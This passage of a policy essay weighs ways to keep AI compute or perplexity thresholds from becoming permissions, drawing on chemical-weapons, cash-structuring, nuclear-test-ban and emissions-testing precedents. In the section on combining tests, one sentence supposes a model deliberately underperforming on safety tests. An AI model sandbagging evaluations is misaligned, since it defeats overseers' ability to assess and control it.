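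The EU's Code of Practice requires some of this caution. Providers can sign the Code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. A signatory chooses where each of its risk tiers begins, but it has to define them in measurable terms, based at least partly on capabilities, and include at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It must also explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in the tests and safeguards. Every signatory must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, so OpenAI, which signed, could drop persuasion from its own framework but still has to consider it in Europe.

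At the end of November 2026, both companies called for common rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory outside testing and a power for regulators to block unsafe models, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next tokens probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

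exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a lower figure is better.

A company can calculate perplexity without deciding what counts as help to a terrorist, but companies divide text into tokens differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one in sixteen. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity is 16. The other splits it into two tokens with a probability of one in four each, so its perplexity is 4, although the predictions are equally good.

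OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI would therefore use perplexity alongside other tests. On its own, perplexity would be a less direct measure of danger than the tests companies use now, and it would miss some of the same gains that a count of training compute misses.

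## Which rule designs stop a cap from becoming a permission?

Companies could still build any model that complied with a shared perplexity threshold. Lawmakers and treaty negotiators in other fields have faced the same problem, and some of their answers have been in use long enough to judge.

### Keep a general ban above the number

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets many numerical thresholds. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, and it must declare any laboratory that makes more than 100 grams of them a year. For chemicals on the least restricted list, a country must declare a plant once the plant makes 30 tonnes a year.

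None of these figures defines a chemical weapon. Article II, published online by the OPCW, the inspecting body, covers every toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The lists, known as schedules, only identify chemicals for declaration and inspection. They "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the annex that contains them (OPCW, 2019).

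The quantity held is therefore evidence of its purpose. Nitrogen mustard is on the strictest schedule, but doctors have used it to treat cancer. A hospital can easily explain a few grams. Half a tonne would be within the one-tonne limit but would still count as a chemical weapon, because no hospital needs that much.

The general ban has also covered chemicals that the lists left out. Chlorine is not on any schedule because water companies use it everywhere, but OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used it as a weapon. The 2018 Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, also violated the convention, although member states did not add that family of chemicals to the schedules until the next year.

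A rule based on purpose is hard to verify because an inspector can weigh a stockpile but can't see what its owner intends. Some negotiators have avoided the question of purpose for this reason. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Ifft describes how American and Soviet officials in the 1970s used location to distinguish weapons tests from nuclear explosions for digging canals. An explosion at a declared weapons site counted as a weapons test, and one anywhere else counted as peaceful.

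People can also exploit the list of permitted purposes. The convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an opioid gas, and more than 120 hostages died. The member states did not decide until 2021, over Russia's objection, that spraying such chemicals was not a legitimate form of law enforcement.

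Two of the AI rules already discussed include a general provision that can apply even below the numerical threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, and the draft treaty on superintelligence bans building one by any means. But a ban based on purpose would miss much of the danger from AI. People who stockpile sarin usually know what it is for, whereas a company could build an uncontrollable model while intending only to sell a programming assistant. The general ban would have to be based on what a system can do, or on the risk its developer took.

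Quantity could still be useful evidence. If a company says it is training a model to transcribe speech and reserves enough chips for 10²⁵ FLOP, a regulator has good reason to ask why it needs that much compute.

### Forbid people to split their way under the line

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer may try to avoid the report by making several smaller transactions. In 1986 Congress made it a crime, called structuring, to do this to evade the reporting rule.

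The U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) involved a blatant example of the practice. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 from blackjack and came to pay with a bag of cash. A casino official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque for any amount. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. He bought eight cheques for $9,500 each and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt.

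The Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The statute punished only people who broke it "willfully", and the majority held that prosecutors had to prove he knew that splitting the money was illegal. Justice Ginsburg wrote that structuring was "not inevitably nefarious". A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to make a tax audit less likely, and other people might fear that a report would attract burglars. She also cited an 1873 opinion about a two-cent duty on cheques of $20 or more, in which the Court had considered it lawful to avoid the duty by paying a $20 debt with two $10 cheques.

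Justice Blackmun replied for the dissenters that anyone convicted of structuring must have known about the reporting rule and set out to evade it, so he could hardly complain of a lack of notice. Congress sided with him in September 1994, eight months after the decision, by giving structuring a separate penalty clause without the word "willfully". Prosecutors must still prove that a customer meant to avoid the report, but not that he knew structuring was a crime.

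The government could also seize structured money through civil forfeiture, which had never required proof of willfulness. In a 2017 audit of seizures by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) found that the money came from a lawful source in 91% of the 278 sampled investigations where auditors could establish the source. In 231 of them the owners had not broken tax law either, and they forfeited $17.3 million, an average of about $75,000 each, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

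The businesses included jewellers, restaurants and petrol stations. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *IRS seizing millions from innocent people, Treasury reports* quotes the audit's finding that the Justice Department had encouraged "quick hits", cases where agents could seize property quickly. The IRS had announced in October 2014 that it would stop pursuing lawful money, but the auditors found that some problems continued. Money Laundering Watch (2017) reported that members of both parties had reintroduced a bill to restrict these seizures. Congress enacted the restriction in 2019. The IRS may now seize structured money only if it came from a crime or its owner split it up to conceal a crime.

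Nobody has shown that the law leads fewer people to split their deposits. The law does make bunching a clue, because a run of $9,500 deposits looks suspicious. But the audit shows a risk of making it an offence to avoid a number. Agents could meet their targets by finding people who had avoided the report, whether or not those people had laundered any money.

An AI rule of this kind would need to distinguish splitting from cutting back. Ratzlaf split his cash among several cheques but still moved the same amount. A developer who planned a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and trains with 9 × 10²⁴ instead has used less compute and should not be punished for it. But if a developer makes ten runs of 2 × 10²⁴ and combines the results in one model, a regulator should count the total of 2 × 10²⁵.

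A rule that adds up all the compute behind a model would do this without an inquiry into motive. Similarly, banks have to add up the cash transactions they know a customer has made in a single day. But each of Ratzlaf's banks knew about only its own cheque. A regulator would have the same problem if a developer rented chips from several companies that didn't share their records.

### Move the line to zero

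A limit of zero leaves no allowance to use. The rule that crews must keep a shark's fins attached works this way, since one loose fin is a violation. The history of nuclear testing lets us compare a generous cap with a limit of zero.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit did not take effect until 1976. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that both countries were free to test larger designs in the meantime, and that American laboratories used the time to gather data for their next generation of warheads. In the following 14 years, the United States carried out about 220 tests and the Soviet Union about 278.

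Some supporters of a full ban thought the cap was too high to mean anything. They also argued, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, that a threshold would be hard to remove once it was in a treaty. The weapons laboratories wanted to test as close to the limit as they could, so the two governments agreed to overlook "one or two slight unintended breaches per year". By 1987 an American official was defending further tests "as permitted by existing treaties" (quoted in von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*, 1987). He spoke as though the treaty had authorised smaller tests, when it had only left them unprohibited.

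Ifft, who helped negotiate the treaty, instead calls the cap a real constraint. Between 1972 and 1976, the Soviet Union conducted at least 24 tests above 150 kilotons and the United States at least 13. Underground tests of any size had been lawful before, so the cap only restricted what the two countries could do. The critics had a stronger case about politics. An earlier treaty, in 1963, had banned all tests except underground ones, and the National Academies chapter finds that it relieved public pressure so much that 14 years passed before serious negotiations on a full ban resumed.

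The 150-kiloton cap also became less restrictive over time. Missiles became more accurate and so needed less powerful warheads, and designers got better at using small explosions to predict how large ones would behave, as van der Vink and Paine note.

Checking the cap was difficult because officials had to measure an explosion as well as detect it. Seismologists estimated the yield, q, from the magnitude of the shock waves, M:

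M = A + B × log q + a correction for local geology.

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the yield, a small error in the magnitude M becomes a large error in the yield q. If B is 0.75 (an illustrative figure, as the American values were secret), overestimating the magnitude by 0.2 makes an explosion look 1.85 times as powerful as it was, so a legal 150-kiloton test would appear to be about 277 kilotons. When the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the formula it used for Nevada gave a yield of 300 kilotons. American accusations of Soviet cheating rested on such estimates and helped delay ratification until 1990.

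A much lower cap was also possible. In 1986 and 1987 the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and colleagues argue that this figure was less arbitrary than 150 because modern warheads use a little fusion fuel to boost the first stage of the explosion, which they estimate takes at least about 0.4 kilotons. A one-kiloton cap would have let weapon designers test very little of military value. The amount of slack may not matter much if a cap is below the level at which the prohibited practice becomes useful.

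The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion and gives no figure at all. Even so, someone has to decide what counts as an explosion. According to the Arms Control Association, the American government says the negotiating countries agreed that the treaty forbids any supercritical chain reaction, meaning one that grows exponentially. If each fission causes k more on average, then after n generations there are

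kⁿ

fissions for every one at the start. With k at 0.9 the reaction dies out. With k at 2.7 it grows a thousandfold in seven generations. The line at k = 1 marks a physical difference, unlike a line at 150 kilotons, but it still leaves some experiments below it. The United States carried out 28 "subcritical" ones between 1997 and August 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

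Outsiders can't measure k, and seismic stations may miss a very small explosion. Doubts about detecting such tests contributed to the US Senate's refusal to approve the treaty in 1999, according to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit. In 2019 the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency suggested that Russia was probably breaking the zero limit. When a reporter pressed him, he said only that Russia had the "capability" to do so, according to an Arms Control Association paper.

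The treaty has never entered into force, because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States, haven't. Yet only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. The end of the Cold War must explain much of that, since Russia and the United States had stopped testing before 1996. But a limit of zero makes any detected test a scandal, while under the old cap the two countries could carry out about 35 tests a year between them without breaking a rule.

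A compute limit can't be zero, because hospitals and weather forecasters train models too. A zero limit suits acts that a developer either does or doesn't do. A regulator could forbid companies from releasing the weights of any model above a capability threshold, or from letting a model change its own training without a person's approval. The regulator would still need to define the boundaries of those acts, just as "explosion" had to be defined.

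### Use several measures, or measure the practice itself

Adding a second measure helps only if the rule applies when either limit is reached. The 2022 chip controls covered only chips that reached both limits, and Nvidia's A800 reached just one, so it didn't need a licence.

In this invented example, a regulator has three tests whose errors are independent. Each test flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The overall error rates depend heavily on how the regulator combines the tests.

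| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 80% | 5% |
| Must fail all three | 51% | About 0.01% |
| Must fail any one | 99% | 14% |

A rule that flags a model for failing any one test misses very few dangerous models but nearly triples the number of harmless ones flagged. That may be acceptable if flagged models are evaluated further, but much less so if they are banned. Real tests also share weaknesses. A model that deliberately does badly on one safety test may do badly on all of them, in which case the second and third tests would add little.

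Regulators can also try to observe what happens in ordinary use. Until 2017 European officials tested cars' exhaust only in laboratories, and Volkswagen had fitted diesels with software that detected the test and cut emissions while it lasted. New models then also had to pass a test on public roads, with instruments attached to the exhaust. In roadside measurements since then, diesels approved under this test have emitted much less than earlier ones. But the road test also needed a numerical limit, and the EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit because traffic and weather vary. That allowed 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre instead of 80.

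The biological passport in cycling combined both approaches by using several blood measurements and taking many of them without warning. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a road test is monitoring models in ordinary use and collecting incident reports. This catches harm that no compute count or benchmark would have predicted, but only after people have started using the model.

### Revise the number on a schedule

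A fixed threshold can become stricter or looser over time. The US Treasury set the $10,000 reporting level in the early 1970s, when that sum was worth more than $70,000 in 2025 dollars. By 2025, banks were therefore reporting transactions worth far less in real terms than those Congress had in mind. A compute threshold, by contrast, becomes looser over time.

The best-known success of scheduled revision is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It originally required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ones. It also required members to review the science at least every four years, and it allowed a large majority to tighten the limits for everyone without a new treaty. In 1990 members agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Manufacturers had already found substitutes, which made agreement easier than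 it would be for AI.

A formula could lower a compute limit without a vote:

L(t) = L₀ / gᵗ,

where L₀ is the starting limit and g is the yearly gain in training efficiency. With g set at 3, the limit would fall by a factor of 27 in three years. The difficulty is choosing g. Ho and colleagues' range for the time it takes the required compute to halve, from 5 to 14 months, implies an actual gain over three years of anywhere from 6-fold to about 150-fold. At the top of that range, developers under the falling limit could still train models equivalent to more than five times the original limit. At the bottom, the formula would have tightened the limit more than four times as much as necessary.

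People who benefit from a looser limit will also try to influence any revision, and they usually know the most about it. The setting of the 150-kiloton limit illustrates this. In the oral history *Ernest Graves*, Graves, an American general who oversaw nuclear weapons work, recalls hearing of a proposal for 50 kilotons and asking the weapons laboratories to study it. They concluded that it would be a real problem for improving designs. According to van der Vink and Paine, the government's arms control agency then recommended 75 kilotons, President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and his secretary of state raised that to 150 overnight because the defence secretary insisted. Seismologists could have monitored a limit of 75, 100 or 150 kilotons.

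Regulators can make capture harder by choosing what happens to a compute limit when officials do nothing. If the limit falls every year unless officials publish reasons for keeping it, companies have to argue for a looser limit in public. Under a limit that stays the same until officials act, companies only need to cause delay, and each year of delay loosens the rule because better training methods get more capability from the same compute. A schedule published in advance would also create less uncertainty for developers than sudden changes, since they could see the limit for the year in which they planned to train.

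### Hide the line, or inspect at random

People can't aim for a limit if they don't know where it is. If the government announced that the speed limit was somewhere between 50 and 60 mph and revealed the exact number only in court, a cautious driver would stay at 50.

The arithmetic is less encouraging. Let the limit be equally likely to fall anywhere between a and c, let each extra mile per hour be worth b to the driver, and let the fine be F. Each extra mile per hour then adds F/(c − a) to the expected fine, and she speeds up whenever

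b > F/(c − a).

Suppose a speed limit is hidden, and a driver knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 60. If the fine is $100, each extra unit of speed in that range adds $10 to her expected fine. If she values each unit at $5, she stops at 50. If the fine is only $40, each unit adds $4, and she drives at 60 or more. Drivers who make the same calculation will therefore bunch at the bottom of the range or go past the top. Real drivers would guess differently about the limit and spread out, but hiding it slows them only if the fine is large.

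The stronger objection to a secret limit is that it would be unfair. In *Ratzlaf*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated the principle that "fair warning should be given to the world" about what the law will punish. A secret limit would violate that principle more badly than Montana's vague speed rule did. A company also couldn't tell whether a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars was legal.

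Random inspection avoids most of this problem, because everyone knows the rule and only the timing of the check is uncertain. A company that would gain G by breaking a rule has reason to obey if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that an inspection catches it. Suppose a provider could save €2 million by not evaluating a model that it knows belongs in the EU's systemic-risk class despite being under the compute threshold. With a fine of €15 million, inspectors would need to catch slightly more than 13% of such cases.

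There is good evidence that audits change behaviour. In an experiment in Denmark with about 40,000 taxpayers, officials audited a random half and later sent some people letters threatening an audit. Both the audits and the letters led people to report more income, but only income that nobody else reported to the tax office. Developers' compute totals are mostly self-reported, so random checks might make them much more accurate. Checks would be less useful for assessing a model's capabilities, because even an honest inspector may not know what to look for. Regulators could also tell developers which abilities matter but keep some test questions secret, as many examiners do, so that developers can't train a model on the answers.

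### What each remedy gives up

Every remedy gives up some of the certainty and easy enforcement of a numerical limit, but some give up more than others. A general ban leaves people unsure how an inspector will judge their conduct. Anti-avoidance rules make an otherwise lawful amount illegal if the motive is wrong. Lowering the limit to zero keeps more certainty but forbids some harmless conduct. Limits based on several measures take more work to check than a limit based on one.

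The loss can still be small. Kaplow's break-even point had a rule paying for itself once n × s exceeded F, where n was the number of uses, s the saving on each and F the extra cost of writing it. If officials also have to apply a general ban in a share q of those cases, and save nothing there, the condition becomes

(1 − q) × n × s > F.

If a tenth of the cases also needed an officer's judgment, the speed limit in the earlier example would break even after about 55,600 uses instead of 50,000. The limit would still settle most cases without that judgment, as the 0.08% alcohol limit does alongside the separate offence of driving while impaired.

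For AI, the share of difficult cases could be much higher, because the few models near any threshold are the ones regulators most need to judge. Regulators also need staff who can evaluate a model. A legislature that writes a general ban without funding those staff gives up certainty for little benefit.

In the table, "substitution" means complying with a numerical limit by shifting to something it doesn't cover, as Nvidia did with memory bandwidth. A remedy counts as having evidence if it has worked in at least one real case, in AI or elsewhere.

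| Failure | Remedies with evidence | Remedies with only an argument so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Slack** | General ban (unlisted chemical weapons, impaired driving); zero line (attached fins) | Designating AI models below a compute threshold |
| **Bunching** | Personal baselines (fewer extreme blood readings in cycling); random audits (Danish taxpayers) | Anti-splitting rules, which led to seizures but have no measured effect on splitting; hidden limits |
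| **Substitution** | Measuring the practice itself (road tests for diesels); a better measure (the 2023 chip rule, for training only) | A general ban based on what an AI system can do |
| **Drift** | Scheduled review with majority voting (Montreal Protocol) | A compute limit that falls by formula; a limit that falls unless officials justify keeping it |
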